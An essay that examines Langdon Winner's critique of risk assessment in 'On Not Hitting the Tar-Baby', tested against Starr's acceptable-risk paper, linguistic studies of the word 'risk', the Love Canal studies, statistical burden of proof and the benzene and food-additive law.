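# Langdon Winner's critique of risk assessment in "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby"

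## The chapter and the rise of risk assessment

Risk assessment is the expert practice of identifying a possible harm, estimating its likelihood and size, and judging whether it is acceptable. Government agencies in the United States began using it in the 1970s to help settle questions such as how much of a chemical workers may breathe and how safe a nuclear reactor has to be. In "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby", the eighth chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people who want limits on industry should hesitate to take part in risk assessment. He thought they weaken their case as soon as they agree to discuss a technology as a "risk".

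Winner, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, writes about how technical systems order political life. When the Society for Social Studies of Science awarded him its Bernal Prize in 2020, the committee named "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) as his most cited article. His acceptance speech appeared in 2021 as *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*.

An earlier version of the chapter appeared in Mary Gibson's collection *To Breathe Freely* (1985), with the longer title "On Not Hitting the Tar-Baby: Risk Assessment and Conservatism". Winner then included it in the last part of his own book, *The Whale and the Reactor*. That part examines how the words "nature", "risk" and "values" affect public argument. In the preface, he complains that people debating technology consider only efficiency and risk thoroughly and neglect broader questions. In the second edition (2020), the chapter is retitled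 "Risk Assessment: A Hazardous Pursuit".

The old title comes from a tale in Joel Chandler Harris's Uncle Remus stories, which Winner retells on the chapter's last page. Brer Fox mixes tar with turpentine, shapes it into a little figure, sets it beside the road and hides in the bushes. Brer Rabbit says good morning to the figure, takes its silence as an insult and punches it. His paw sticks. He tries the other paw, then both hind feet, then his head, while the fox rolls on the ground laughing.

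Winner adds no commentary, but the tar figure is easily read as the debate about risk. The rabbit traps himself by striking a figure that never does anything, and each further blow gets another limb stuck. Similarly, an environmental group that disputes an official estimate of cancer deaths soon needs an estimate of its own. It then has to defend its method and answer the experts who disagree, and it ends up deep in an argument about estimates when all it wanted was to stop the pollution.

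### From safety margins to estimates of risk

Engineers and toxicologists had long protected people without estimating risk. Whipple (1986), in *Fundamentals of Risk Assessment*, describes the older method, the safety factor. An engineer worked out the load a bridge was likely to bear, erring on the high side, and designed it for two or three times as much. A toxicologist found the dose at which animals or human volunteers showed ill effects and set the permitted exposure at a small fraction of it. Typically nobody knew what probability of failure remained, only that failures were rare.

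Whipple gives several reasons why this stopped being enough. Safety margins improve by trial and error, and nobody wanted to rely on accidents to make nuclear power plants safer. Cancer-causing substances were a different problem, because the harm appears late and there may be no safe dose. Regulators could wait for clear evidence that people had become ill or died, or they could ban whatever caused tumours in animals, however slight the exposure. Whipple thinks the first course had become politically infeasible and the second had always been impractical, which left numerical estimates. Radiation scientists had worked in a similar way since the early 1950s. Whipple attributes the wider change to "an anxious public and a politicized regulatory environment" rather than to a scientific breakthrough.

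New laws also contributed to the rise of risk assessment. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for any proposed action that would significantly affect the environment. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, when work was causing roughly 100,000 deaths a year. As the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette recounts in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), it and similar agencies directed many of the first risk assessments, including those of asbestos.

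Shrader-Frechette divides risk assessment into three stages. Assessors first identify a hazard, then estimate the level and extent of the harm it might do, and finally evaluate whether the danger is acceptable relative to other hazards. For an industrial solvent, they would ask whether it causes tumours, how many workers would develop them at present exposures, and whether that number is tolerable given the job's other dangers. Policymakers choose a response, such as regulation, prohibition or a tax, only after these stages. The third stage openly involves judgment, but she holds that value judgments enter the first two as well.

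Whipple makes two points that are hard to reconcile with Winner's suspicions. Under the old method, technical people decided together how dangerous a thing was and how much danger to accept. A published estimate separates the two questions and lets non-experts take part in deciding how much danger to accept. An estimate can also reveal dangers that the experts have neglected. The first overall risk assessment of nuclear power plants, the Rasmussen Report of 1975, found that small coolant leaks, interruptions of emergency power and human error all contributed significantly to the danger, while federal safety research was concentrating on large leaks. Research priorities changed only after many more studies and the accident at Three Mile Island. Whipple was hardly neutral, since he worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the American electricity industry, but his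 Rasmussen example is a good one.

By the end of the 1970s risk assessment had spread well beyond the agencies. The organisers of a two-day meeting at the U.S. Congress on balancing risks against benefits had planned for about 100 people but came to expect 200 or more at some sessions. A related movement, technology assessment, had grown over the same years, and Congress founded an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies. Winner attended a couple of its gatherings. Decades later, in his prize speech, he recalled that scholars sat around an inner rectangle of tables while observers, many of them from business firms, sat around an outer one, and that the observers consistently felt Congress should not limit companies' plans. He said the arrangement had seemed insignificant to him at the time.

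### Starr's 1969 paper

In his notes, Winner names two works that helped put "risk" at the centre of discussion: Chauncey Starr's article in *Science*, "Social Benefit Versus Technological Risk" (1969), and William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976). Starr, who was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know how much risk of accidental death a society will accept in return for the benefits of a technology.

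Chauncey Starr looked at the risks people had already put up with instead of asking them, a method economists call revealed preference. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes the two assumptions behind it: that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns of deaths in the public use of technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions.

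Starr began with miners and found that their accident rates rose roughly with the cube of their wages. He then estimated the deaths and the money benefits that went with a range of other activities, and plotted voluntary and involuntary ones separately. The involuntary group held just four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. From all this he drew three tentative conclusions. The acceptable risk R seemed to grow with about the third power of the benefit B:

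R ∝ B³

so that people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. And the ordinary death rate from disease seemed to serve people as a psychological yardstick for judging other risks.

Starr's figures did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the same data by computer. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose as the 1.8 power of benefit. For involuntary ones, it rose as about the sixth power, once they had excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two fitted lines cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 separates them. The cube law for miners did not hold either. Most of a miner's wage pays for work rather than danger, and after Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour as basic pay, the relation was close to a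 straight line.

Starr's estimates of benefits were shaky as well. He valued electric power at about $1,000 per person per year, based on how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the gross product of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries, and got about $100. They did not insist on their own number, but under a cube law a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks. They also noted that Starr had properly hedged his results, but that other writers had often cited them without the hedges.

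The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had already criticized Starr's comparison of nuclear and conventional power in a *Washington Post* column of January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station. If a nuclear catastrophe counted as ten fatal cancers, a reactor could have one every two and a half years without causing more deaths than a conventional station. The owners' need to protect their investment would then limit accidents more strictly than the comparison of deaths. Lederberg called these "the wrong questions for risk analysis". He wanted analysts to look for possible trouble, and he pointed out that a count of deaths left out fetal injury and genetic mutation.

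Starr wrote back from UCLA in January 1970, six days after the column appeared. He said the comparison was meant to show precisely that protecting capital can require more safety than the public demands, and that he had called his count of deaths a first phase. He said the paper described the trade-offs society already makes, and he denied that it advocated nuclear power or any standard of social value.

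That is a fair account of Starr's intentions, but describing is hard to separate from prescribing here. Otway and Cohen thought he was trying to establish criteria for national decisions about acceptable risk. If past deaths reveal what people prefer, then any danger they have lived with counts as evidence of what they will accept, even if they never knew about it or could not refuse it. Winner does not examine Starr's method, and describes him only as an engineer and advocate of nuclear power who is well advised to make "risk" his main theme. Even so, the method is a clear example of the bias towards existing practice that worries Winner.

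### Fear, reform and the backfire

Winner's own account begins with fear. He observes that most political arguments require people to agree on a good deal, while an argument about physical danger requires very little agreement. People who disagree about abortion, welfare payments and arms control can still act together against something that might poison them, and this narrow consensus can be very strong.

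Winner takes the idea that shared fear can bring people to agree from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, whom he playfully calls the first modern writer on risk assessment. Hobbes imagined people living without any government. Even the strongest can be attacked in an unguarded moment, so they all fear one another, and this makes them willing to accept a common authority when they can agree on nothing else. Environmentalists and consumer groups have also drawn on shared fear, and Winner adds that the military has used it to win support for expensive weapons.

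Fear of obvious dangers has often led to remedies. After trains collided head-on along single-track lines in New England in the mid-nineteenth century, state legislatures passed regulations. When several British Comet jets crashed, investigators traced the fault to the aluminium body and the manufacturer redesigned the plane. Reformers noticed that alarm gets results. Upton Sinclair, a socialist, wrote dozens of books against capitalism, but the one that changed the law was *The Jungle* (1906), about unhealthy conditions in the Chicago stockyards. Ivan Illich opened *Medical Nemesis* (1976) with the claim that the medical establishment had become a major threat to health. He started with illnesses caused by doctors, but his main target was the social organisation of modern medicine, which he thought oppressive wherever it appeared.

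Winner calls this strategy a conceptual Trojan horse, and he has some sympathy for it. In a country strongly committed to capitalism, a critic who finds poison in the water gets much more of a hearing than one who directly attacks the power of large corporations. But he thinks the strategy backfired in the 1970s. Questions once discussed in terms of an "environmental crisis" or "health hazards" gradually became questions of "risk", a word which implies that a danger should be weighed rather than removed. Reformers had based their wider criticism on particular dangers, and those dangers could now be studied endlessly.

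Winner's only historical evidence for the change of vocabulary is the note on Starr and Lowrance. He doesn't survey what agencies or newspapers wrote. The laws partly fit his account, since public alarm helped produce them and they created a demand for the estimates he distrusts. Whipple gives the regulators a more ordinary motive, which is that they had to do something about carcinogens they could neither ignore nor ban outright. The two accounts are compatible, because the backfire Winner describes could have happened without anyone planning it.

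Winner's thesis is that self-conscious risk assessment adds "a distinctly conservative influence", by which he means only that it tends to favour the status quo. He expects it to "delay, complicate, and befuddle issues" in ways that leave industry relatively free of limits set by society. He says some social interests can expect to lose the risk debate simply by entering it.

Winner says that many of the people who do risk assessment are not politically conservative, and that many came to it with what he calls noble goals. He says much of the solid writing in the field tries to defend the people and places most likely to suffer harm, and he hopes such work will flourish. He distances himself from the view, which he attributes in a note to David Noble, among others, that selfish economic interests have corrupted the whole field. He attributes the trouble to the everyday meaning of the word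 "risk", not to misuse of the method. He limits this claim to "a society like ours", which is industrial and market-oriented, and to most of the circumstances in which the subject is likely to come up.

This makes the argument harder to dismiss than an accusation of bad faith, and also harder to test. Showing that risk assessors are honest would not refute it. The argument would be weaker if critics of various technologies had repeatedly adopted the language of risk and won stricter limits than they could have won without it.

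## What the word "risk" concedes

People sometimes decide to take a risk, Winner points out, whereas they usually try to avoid a hazard or get rid of it. His argument from language starts with that difference, and it has three premises:

1. To call a practice a risk is to show that one is willing to weigh its possible harm against an expected gain.
2. Anyone who does this concedes that the practice does some good, and that the people exposed to the harm get a share of the good.
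3. Critics of the practice may want to deny both of these things, or at least to question them.

He concludes that critics who take up the word put themselves at a disadvantage before anyone has estimated anything.

Someone who calls a harm a "risk" tacitly concedes that its source also does good. Winner says that "danger", "peril", "hazard" and "threat" don't presuppose this. A New Englander who talks about "the risks of acid rain" isn't praising coal-fired power stations, but the owner of one would sound sensible replying that every source of electricity has its risks and that New Englanders seem to like electricity. If she had talked about dead fish in the lake, the same reply would have sounded like a change of subject. She may not even get any of the electricity, since the power station could be several states away.

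### The open pit

When people call something a "hazard", Winner says, they assume that they can show fairly easily, given adequate evidence, that the hazard exists, and that reasonable people will then usually agree on what to do. His example is a deep, open pit beside a path where children walk to school. Whoever is responsible for the pit should fill it or fence it off. Nobody asks how many children per thousand are likely to fall in, or what the owner gains by leaving it open. Winner treats an industrial polluter the same way. If people have good reason to believe that a factory is endangering their health, it seems reasonable to insist that it stop polluting or cut back sharply.

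The pit is an easy case because anyone can see it, everyone knows what happens to a child who falls in, and a fence is cheap. A chemical in the drinking water may have none of these features. The factory example also starts from "good reason to believe" that the factory makes people ill, and finding that out is a large part of the experts' job. Even the people who fence the pit have arguably weighed the cost against the danger, though they did it in an instant because a fence costs little and a child's life matters a great deal. If the hole were a quarry that employed half the town and needed six miles of fencing, they would argue about how much fence to build and who should pay.

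Winner can reply that he wrote "fairly easily" and "usually", and that he was describing the attitude people start with. Even people arguing about the quarry would start from the view that children shouldn't fall in. The Comet jets are a better example than the pit, because neither the cause of the crashes nor the remedy was obvious at first, yet the inquiry was still a search for a remedy. The pit therefore supports only the modest claim that "hazard" suggests removal as the default, not that industrial hazards are easy to prove or cheap to remove.

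### Courage and the Mobil advertisement

Winner's examples of risk in everyday speech come from business, sport and gambling. An investor risks capital in the hope of a profit. A football team in a close game uses its last attempt to run for the yard it needs. A gambler in Las Vegas plays blackjack for a big payoff. The chapter's epigraph quotes Monty Hall, host of the game show *Let's Make a Deal*: "Every time you make a move, you take a risk." All these people have chosen to play and hope to win. Winner thinks this association is strong enough to make Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks "largely misleading", because the word "risk" already suggests that people have accepted the danger willingly.

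American culture also admires people who take economic risks. Winner says that someone who stakes money, skill and reputation on a new venture gets credit for good character, while someone who worries about the side effects looks timid. He quotes the writer Samuel Florman, who described fears of technology as phobias and said that people "of sound mind" accept the negligible risk that comes with great material benefits.

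Winner's main example is an advertisement titled "Risky business", which the oil company Mobil placed in *Parade* magazine on 12 December 1982. It opens with lawn mowers, vacuum cleaners, bathtubs and stairs, which according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission had caused almost a million accidents in a year. Mobil argues that most people accept these risks because of the proven benefits, yet there are still calls for a "risk-free society". Winner replies that he had read large portions of the literature on energy, the environment and consumer protection and couldn't recall one such call. Under the words "Cold feet", Mobil then says "We're gamblers" and asks for more companies willing to take business risks, especially in energy.

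The meaning of "risk" changes halfway through the advertisement. At first it is the chance that a householder will slip in her own bathtub, and by the end it is the chance that an oil company will lose money. Neither meaning covers the case environmentalists cared about, in which a company profits while other people breathe the fumes. By praising the company's courage in facing a financial loss, the advertisement makes people who object to a physical danger look timid.

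Mobil valued this sort of boldness. In an account of its public relations, Mobil (1981) proudly recalled that *Advertising Age* had named a Mr Warner "Adman of the Year" for 1975, as the representative of a company known for "gutsy" advertising about ideas. One advertisement can't show how Americans in general heard the word "risk", though Winner calls this one typical. It also counts against his contrast between "risk" and "hazard", because Mobil's copywriters call the bathtubs and stairs "hazardous to your health" and still weigh the hazards against the benefits.

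### Naming the harm

Winner advises looking for other ways to define an issue before settling on "risk". People with a toxic waste site in their neighbourhood can say they have a toxic waste problem. They can call dirty air by its old-fashioned name, pollution. New Englanders can talk about "that destructive acid rain" and ask what anyone is going to do about it. A forest can be described as worth preserving in its own right, and dangerous working conditions as a matter of social justice. In the last case, he thinks, people would have less need to compare probabilities, because everybody already knows that American society distributes wealth and opportunity unequally and would not be surprised to learn that it distributes danger the same way.

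Winner is angriest about harm that has already happened. When industry has obviously caused cancers, birth defects or deaths, he regards talk of probabilities as an insult to the victims.

Winner had some reason to think the word "risk" was spreading too far. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published *Risk and Culture*, about why societies fear some dangers more than others. Its reviewer in The New York Review of Books arranged modern fears in a triangle, with acid rain and toxic waste above smoking, pregnancy and mountain climbing, and asked what singles out a few of them from "all the risks we know". Unlike mountaineers, people downwind of a smokestack usually haven't chosen the danger they face, and a single list of "risks" makes this easy to forget.

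Science for the People, a magazine by left-wing scientists, soon printed a long excerpt from the chapter in *Assessing Risk*, its issue for May and June 1986. Drawings alongside it showed a game show whose losing contestant is told that he took the risk when he played. The editors headed the excerpt "Another Name for Danger", which is odd, because Winner's argument depends on "risk" not being another name for danger. They also wrote that "the real name for this nuclear risk is disaster" in a note on the Chernobyl accident, which had just happened.

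By then the disaster had happened. A month earlier, anyone who wanted to close the plant would have had to say that it might melt down, which is a claim about what could happen, whichever noun one uses. Winner allows for this, since he recommends direct description for "past, present, or obvious future harm". A waste site that is already leaking fits that category, but a possible meltdown may not.

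He also makes an exception for practices whose effects are so uncertain that "risk" is the right name for the problem. His example is the worry that a lethal microbe might escape from a laboratory doing recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. He doesn't extend the exception to public policy on genetic engineering. He gives no rule for the wide range of cases between obvious harm and deep uncertainty. Many of the disputes that produced risk assessment fall in that range, including those about low doses of substances known to cause tumours in animals.

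Winner's exception for recombinant DNA also fits badly with his own account of the word "risk". If the word signals a willingness to weigh harm against gain, it should suit recombinant DNA because scientists expected great benefits from it. But Winner says it suits because nobody knew what might go wrong. He uses "risk" here to mean a harm that may or may not happen, without suggesting a bet.

### How people use the word

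Winner relied on his own sense of how English speakers use "risk", but later research has tested the word's usage. Boholm (2012), in *The Semantic Distinction Between "Risk" and "Danger"*, compared the two words in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. With the verb "to risk", the person who acts is also the person who may suffer. With "to endanger", somebody else may suffer. Writers and speakers also tended to use "risk", but not "danger", for rational action directed at a goal. This is close to the distinction Winner relies on. If risking is something people do to themselves for a purpose, then residents who complain of the "risk" from a chemical plant can sound a little as if they had chosen to gamble.

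Boholm found that people commonly use both "risk" and "danger" for bad outcomes that result from what somebody does. According to the thesis *Risk, language and discourse*, the findings partly support and partly contradict the view, associated with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that "risk" presupposes a decision while "danger" does not.

Word associations provide a different kind of evidence. In *On the semantic representation of risk*, Wulff and Mata (2022) asked 1,205 Germans for five words they associated with risk, sorted the answers into groups, and compared the results with existing data for English and Dutch. In English, 37.9% of the associations fell into a group they called Fortune, which includes "money", "profit" and "fun", and 29.6% into one called Threat. Threat was the larger group in German, with 37.5% to Fortune's 30.4%, and the gap was much wider in Dutch, at 48.6% to 15.6%.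 Winner's sense of the word therefore fits the English data fairly well, but the Dutch data less well. However, Fortune also includes words like "health" and "children", so the English figure overstates how often people think of gain.

Many common phrases with the word "risk" imply no gain. A house can be at risk of flooding and a patient at risk of cancer. A baby who survives meningitis may run a risk of disability, but nobody would say that the baby took a risk. "The company risked its workers' lives" is an accusation. Winner overlooks this when he advises against calling a threatened landscape "at risk", as though that phrase also suggested a wager.

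Winner's best reply is that his claim was about practices. He wrote that people don't generally define a *practice* as a risk unless they expect some advantage from it, and neither a flood nor a cancer is a practice. This partly defends his premise for pesticides and power stations. But smoking is also a practice, and people who call it a health risk are usually telling somebody to stop. Calling a practice a risk makes it easy to bring up its benefits, but it doesn't commit the speaker to thinking that they count for much.

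The connotations of "risk" have also changed over time. Researchers using *The Macroscope*, a computer tool for tracing how words change, found that use of "risk" grew rapidly after the 1950s, while "hazard" held steady and "danger" declined. This supplies some of the historical evidence that Winner's chapter lacks. Over two centuries, however, the contexts of "risk" became increasingly negative, and by 2000 its closest associations were with medicine and health. This suggests that the word's gambling overtones may have been weakening even as its use grew.

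Technical usage is even further from Winner's. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common technical meanings, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, and the event's probability. None of the five includes a gain. Safety specialists also treat hazard and risk as complementary. A drum of solvent is a hazard whether or not it leaks, and the risk depends on how likely it is to hurt someone and how badly. An assessment covers both, so specialists don't have to choose between the two words.

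Winner was writing about everyday language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives him some support, since it says technical definitions of "risk" have had virtually no influence on how non-specialists use the word. The technical distinction between hazard and risk can even help his case. A rule that bans whatever causes tumours in animals is based on hazard, while a rule that depends on estimated exposure is based on risk and may let the same substance stay on the market. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to prefer the second rule, but that reason comes from what the law requires and would be just as strong if "risk" had no pleasant associations.

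The word "hazard" also doesn't stop experts from weighing harms against benefits. Kates (1986), in *Managing Technological Hazards*, wrote of "comparative hazard management" and dated its professional beginnings to Starr's paper on risk. Kates hoped for a fairer distribution of technology's risks and benefits. Winner approved of work by Kates and his colleagues at Clark University, citing it in a note as an example of research that tries to protect people. Experts can compare harms and benefits under either name, which counts against Winner's claim that the root of the trouble lies "very simply" in everyday usage.

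### What renaming can do

Cleaning up pollution costs the same whatever people call it. A town that says "poisoned water" instead of "water risk" still has to decide how pure the water should be, and the last traces of a chemical may cost far more to remove than the first. Winner's own demand that pollution "cease or be strongly curtailed" does not specify how strongly, and somebody has to decide that with a budget in mind.

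Winner says that public health, environmental protection and social justice offer rich ways of reaching a decision. He never says that they make the costs disappear, but they can handle costs differently. A city can't afford to prevent every burglary, but its police still treat burglary as a wrong and the budget as a limit on what they can do about it. They don't count cheap second-hand televisions as a benefit that offsets the victims' losses. A town could treat poisoned water in the same way. It might buy the same filter it would have bought after a risk assessment, but the company that poisoned the water would find it harder to argue that cheap paint had compensated the residents.

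This version of Winner's claim survives the objections, and it depends much less on the dictionary meaning of "risk" than his own version does. *The Songlines of Risk* (Jasanoff, 1999) cites him in arguing that framing environmental problems as risk rules out other ways of talking about harm. "Rules out" is a little strong, since a campaigner can use the word in one sentence and demand justice in the next. But the choice of question matters. An official inquiry into the risks of a waste dump will ask how likely the neighbours are to fall ill and whether that likelihood is tolerable, while an inquiry into illegal dumping will ask who did it and who will clean it up. Neighbours who wanted the second inquiry and agreed to the first have conceded something, even if the word "risk" never made them think of gambling.

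## Expert analysis and the burden of proof

Winner argues that agreeing to an inquiry into risk leads to further trouble, because experts then find one reason after another to delay action. They usually start with doubts about causes. Most people think it fairly obvious that dirty air causes cancer in some of those who breathe it, but a risk assessor has to ask how likely the cancer is, how serious it is, and which methods are good enough to measure either. An honest assessor often has to say that the answers are not known.

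Winner thinks this honesty has an unnoticed effect. Scientists follow strict rules about when to accept a finding, and they put "a very high premium" on not being wrong. Officials who adopt these rules also adopt, in effect, a moral rule about when to hold a company responsible for harm. Prudence then comes to mean waiting for better research instead of dealing with a suspected source of injury.

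Because clean-ups are expensive, analysts then ask how much a given reduction in risk is worth, and they weigh cleaner air for a town against consumer prices, taxes and industrial productivity. Winner says that such calculations "by their very nature" give people further reasons to hesitate. That is too strong, because if a filter costs less than treating the illnesses it prevents, the calculation gives people a reason to act quickly. But doing the calculation takes time, and a company can dispute every figure in it.

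### Mistaken fears and "sects"

Psychologists have found that people have a fuzzy idea of how dangerous their everyday activities are. Winner accepts the finding but objects to the way some writers use it. These writers ask why anyone who drives a car, a notorious cause of injury and death, should worry about nuclear power. This shifts the discussion from the safety of the reactor to what is wrong with the driver.

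This conclusion doesn't follow from the research. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who did much of it, reported in "Perception of Risk" (1987) that when asked to estimate yearly deaths, laypeople give roughly the same answers as experts. When asked about "risk", they also consider whether an accident could become a catastrophe or harm future generations. Slovic thought these concerns were legitimate and that experts usually left them out.

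Winner is scathing about Douglas and Wildavsky, whose *Risk and Culture* he had reviewed in 1982 under the title "Pollution as Delusion". As he describes their method, they respond to a complaint about risk by asking what sort of institution the complainer belongs to, instead of taking the complaint at face value. In their account, entrepreneurs accept economic risks without question because the uncertain market gives their work its meaning, while environmental groups are "sects" that need alarming discoveries to keep their members committed and united. Winner says Douglas and Wildavsky find it impossible to answer whether there are any environmental dangers that all reasonable people should take seriously. Because scientists disagree, the two advise scepticism about every claim.

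A group may need a danger to hold it together and still be right about the danger. An official deciding whether to close a well learns nothing about the water from a theory about the people who complained. Shrader-Frechette, who thinks better of risk assessment than Winner does, similarly objects that Douglas and Wildavsky reduce risk to a social construct and neglect the science in it. She says Starr and Whipple make the opposite mistake and neglect the ethics.

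### Who has to prove it

All this study takes time, which favours industry only because the factory keeps running in the meantime. Winner attributes this to American companies' history of introducing countless technologies with little regard for the harm they might do. People came to see the resulting pollution as normal, and past practice became the standard for what is acceptable now. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants cleaner air rather than on the factory's owner.

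This is the most important step in the argument, and it depends little on the word "risk". Suppose a company had to keep its plant closed until it showed that the fumes were harmless. The same uncertainty about causes and disagreement among experts would then keep the plant shut, and the company's lawyers would be the ones complaining about endless study.

### Love Canal

Winner's example of scientific caution comes from Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and the early 1950s, the Hooker chemical company put almost 22,000 tons of waste into an abandoned canal there. The company sold the land to the school board for one dollar, and a school and houses went up on and around it. In August 1978, after chemicals had seeped into yards and basements, the state offered to buy the 239 nearest homes. The state health department soon told the remaining residents that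 they were safe.

Lawyers at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted Hooker to pay for moving these families as well. As Pritchard and Goldfarb (2000) recount in *Love Canal*, the Justice Department demanded evidence that the residents were in danger, and the EPA commissioned a quick study of their chromosomes. Dante Picciano, a geneticist at the Biogenics Corporation in Houston, tested 36 residents and reported abnormalities in 11. He concluded that the residents appeared to be at increased risk of cancer, miscarriages and children with birth defects. But he advised prudence in interpreting the results because he had no "contemporary control population", meaning similar people from elsewhere tested at the same time.

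Winner quotes this advice to show a double standard. Hooker may have dumped its chemicals recklessly, but the scientists who study the consequences and the lawmakers who rely on those scientists must be scrupulously careful.

Picciano's study is an odd choice for this purpose, because other scientists attacked it as careless. The five doctors whom the governor of New York appointed to review the research called the study "a paradigm of administrative ineptitude" (Governor's Panel on hazardous wastes, 1980). Healthy people also have some abnormal chromosomes, and a virus can cause more, so nobody can interpret 11 out of 36 without a control group. A geneticist in Texas looked at Picciano's slides and confirmed what he had seen, but that couldn't make up for the missing control group.

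Picciano's caveat didn't delay action either. On 21 May 1980, a week after the date on his report, President Carter declared an emergency so that about 700 families could move out temporarily. The EPA (1980) admitted that the health studies were preliminary, but its deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, said that "prudence dictates the residents be relocated" while research continued. She meant caution about people's health, whereas Picciano had used "prudence" to mean caution about drawing conclusions. Residents had also pressured the government to act by holding two EPA officials in an office for five hours two days before the declaration, but Winner mentions none of this history.

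Federal researchers later did the comparison properly. According to CDC's *Cytogenetic Patterns in Persons Living near Love Canal*, they took blood from 46 present and former residents, 17 of whom Picciano had tested and 29 of whom had lived in contaminated homes right beside the canal. They compared it with blood from 44 similar people in another part of Niagara Falls, without knowing which samples came from which group, and found no significant difference in chromosome damage. Heath, Nadel and colleagues published the results in *Cytogenic findings in persons living near Love Canal* (1984), two years before Winner's book came out.

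The CDC stated that the follow-up had limits. More than three years had passed since the first evacuations, damage from chemicals may not last that long, and nobody had measured each person's exposure. The researchers also looked only at chromosomes, which are a poor guide to an individual's future health. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether the waste caused miscarriages or cancer, but it does weaken Winner's example, because Picciano's caution now looks sensible.

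The dispute about miscarriages would have been a better example for Winner. Lois Gibbs, a resident, mapped her neighbours' illnesses, which seemed to follow old stream beds that builders had filled in. Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher, then found three times as many miscarriages in "wet" homes near the stream beds as in "dry" ones. The health department had assumed that the chemicals spread evenly outwards from the canal, and had compared the miscarriage rate across the whole area beyond the fence with the normal rate, which could hide an excess along the stream beds. Officials called data collected by housewives useless.

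In early 1979 the department re-examined its own figures and also found too many miscarriages and birth defects in the wet areas. It then offered to move families with a child under two and women who could prove that they were pregnant. This put the burden of proof on the women. As Pritchard and Goldfarb point out, it excluded those in the first weeks of pregnancy, when a fetus is most vulnerable but the tests of the time couldn't yet confirm the pregnancy.

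The panel thought little of Paigen's work because she had relied on questionnaires, no doctor had verified the illnesses, and she had no adequate control group. She told a Time reporter, for *Another look at Love Canal*, that the study was preliminary but that putting it away in a drawer would have been unethical. After two years of research by several agencies, the panel concluded that science had neither established long-term harm nor ruled it out.

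*When Laypeople are Right and Experts are Wrong* (Fjelland, 2016) also reports that Paigen and a researcher from the department both claimed to take a "conservative" approach, but found that they meant opposite things by it. He meant that one should be slow to conclude that Love Canal was unsafe, while she meant that one should be slow to conclude that it was safe. Winner uses the word to mean favouring the status quo, which neither of them meant, but the department's kind of caution had that effect.

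### A doubling that researchers would probably miss

An invented case shows how much can depend on this choice. In a certain town, a factory's fumes really do double the rate of birth defects, from 3% to 6%. Researchers compare 200 births there with 200 births in a town without a factory. On average they will find 12 babies with defects in the first town and 6 in the second. Even if they find exactly these numbers, the usual test doesn't count the difference as significant. The test divides the difference between the two rates by the variation one would expect from chance, using the average rate of 4.5%:

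z = (0.06 − 0.03) / √(2 × 0.045 × 0.955 / 200) ≈ 1.45

A two-sided test at the 5% level, which allows for a difference in either direction, requires a z of at least 1.96. With 6 defects in the comparison town, the researchers would need at least 15 in the factory town. Even if the true rate were doubled, only about 30% of studies this size would show a wide enough gap. To detect the doubling 80% of the time, they would need about 750 births in each group, which might take a small town many years.

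Winner asks whether our judgments about harm must "have only a five percent chance of being wrong". This misreads the 5%, which is the false positive rate, or how often researchers would find a significant difference if the fumes were harmless. It does not cover errors made when the fumes are harmful. In the invented town, researchers who declare the air safe whenever they find no significant difference would then be wrong about 70% of the time.

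The mistake understates Winner's case, because the test protects the factory much better than the babies. Fjelland notes that engineers call a false positive "producer risk", since a company may have to withdraw a harmless product, and a false negative "consumer risk". Researchers customarily set the risk of a false positive at 5% and often don't report the risk of a false negative. Winner compares this to treating dangerous practices as "innocent until proven guilty". Courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is a grave injustice. That reason doesn't apply to a solvent, although its makers and their employees can lose a lot if a regulator bans it by mistake.

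However, the test doesn't settle who should win, because 12 defects against 6 are compatible with anything from a slight fall in the rate to a rise of about seven percentage points. Whether the residents have to prove harm or the company has to prove that its fumes are safe, the side with the burden of proof loses on the same 400 births.

### Benzene and food additives

American law has placed the burden of proof sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the workplace limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. The agency reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. It didn't estimate how many deaths the new limit would prevent. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*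 (1980), the Supreme Court struck the limit down. Justice Stevens, in the leading opinion, said that the agency first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk under the existing limit.

Much of this fits Winner's account. The old limit stayed in force while the agency gathered its evidence, and it didn't adopt the new one until 1987. But the agency had treated benzene much as he recommends treating a hazard, and it lost because it had not assessed the risk. Once it had estimated the risk, it got the limit it had wanted nine years earlier. Stevens's standard of "more likely than not" is also much easier to meet than the statistical significance a scientific journal would expect, and he allowed the agency to use assumptions that err on the side of protecting workers.

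Congress had treated food differently. Under a 1958 law, a manufacturer has to show that a new additive is safe before selling it. The law's Delaney clause, named after Congressman James Delaney, prevents any additive from being considered safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Officials can't weigh benefits such as a longer shelf life against the risk of cancer. The ban still requires a finding that the additive causes cancer, but not an estimate of how many people will get it.

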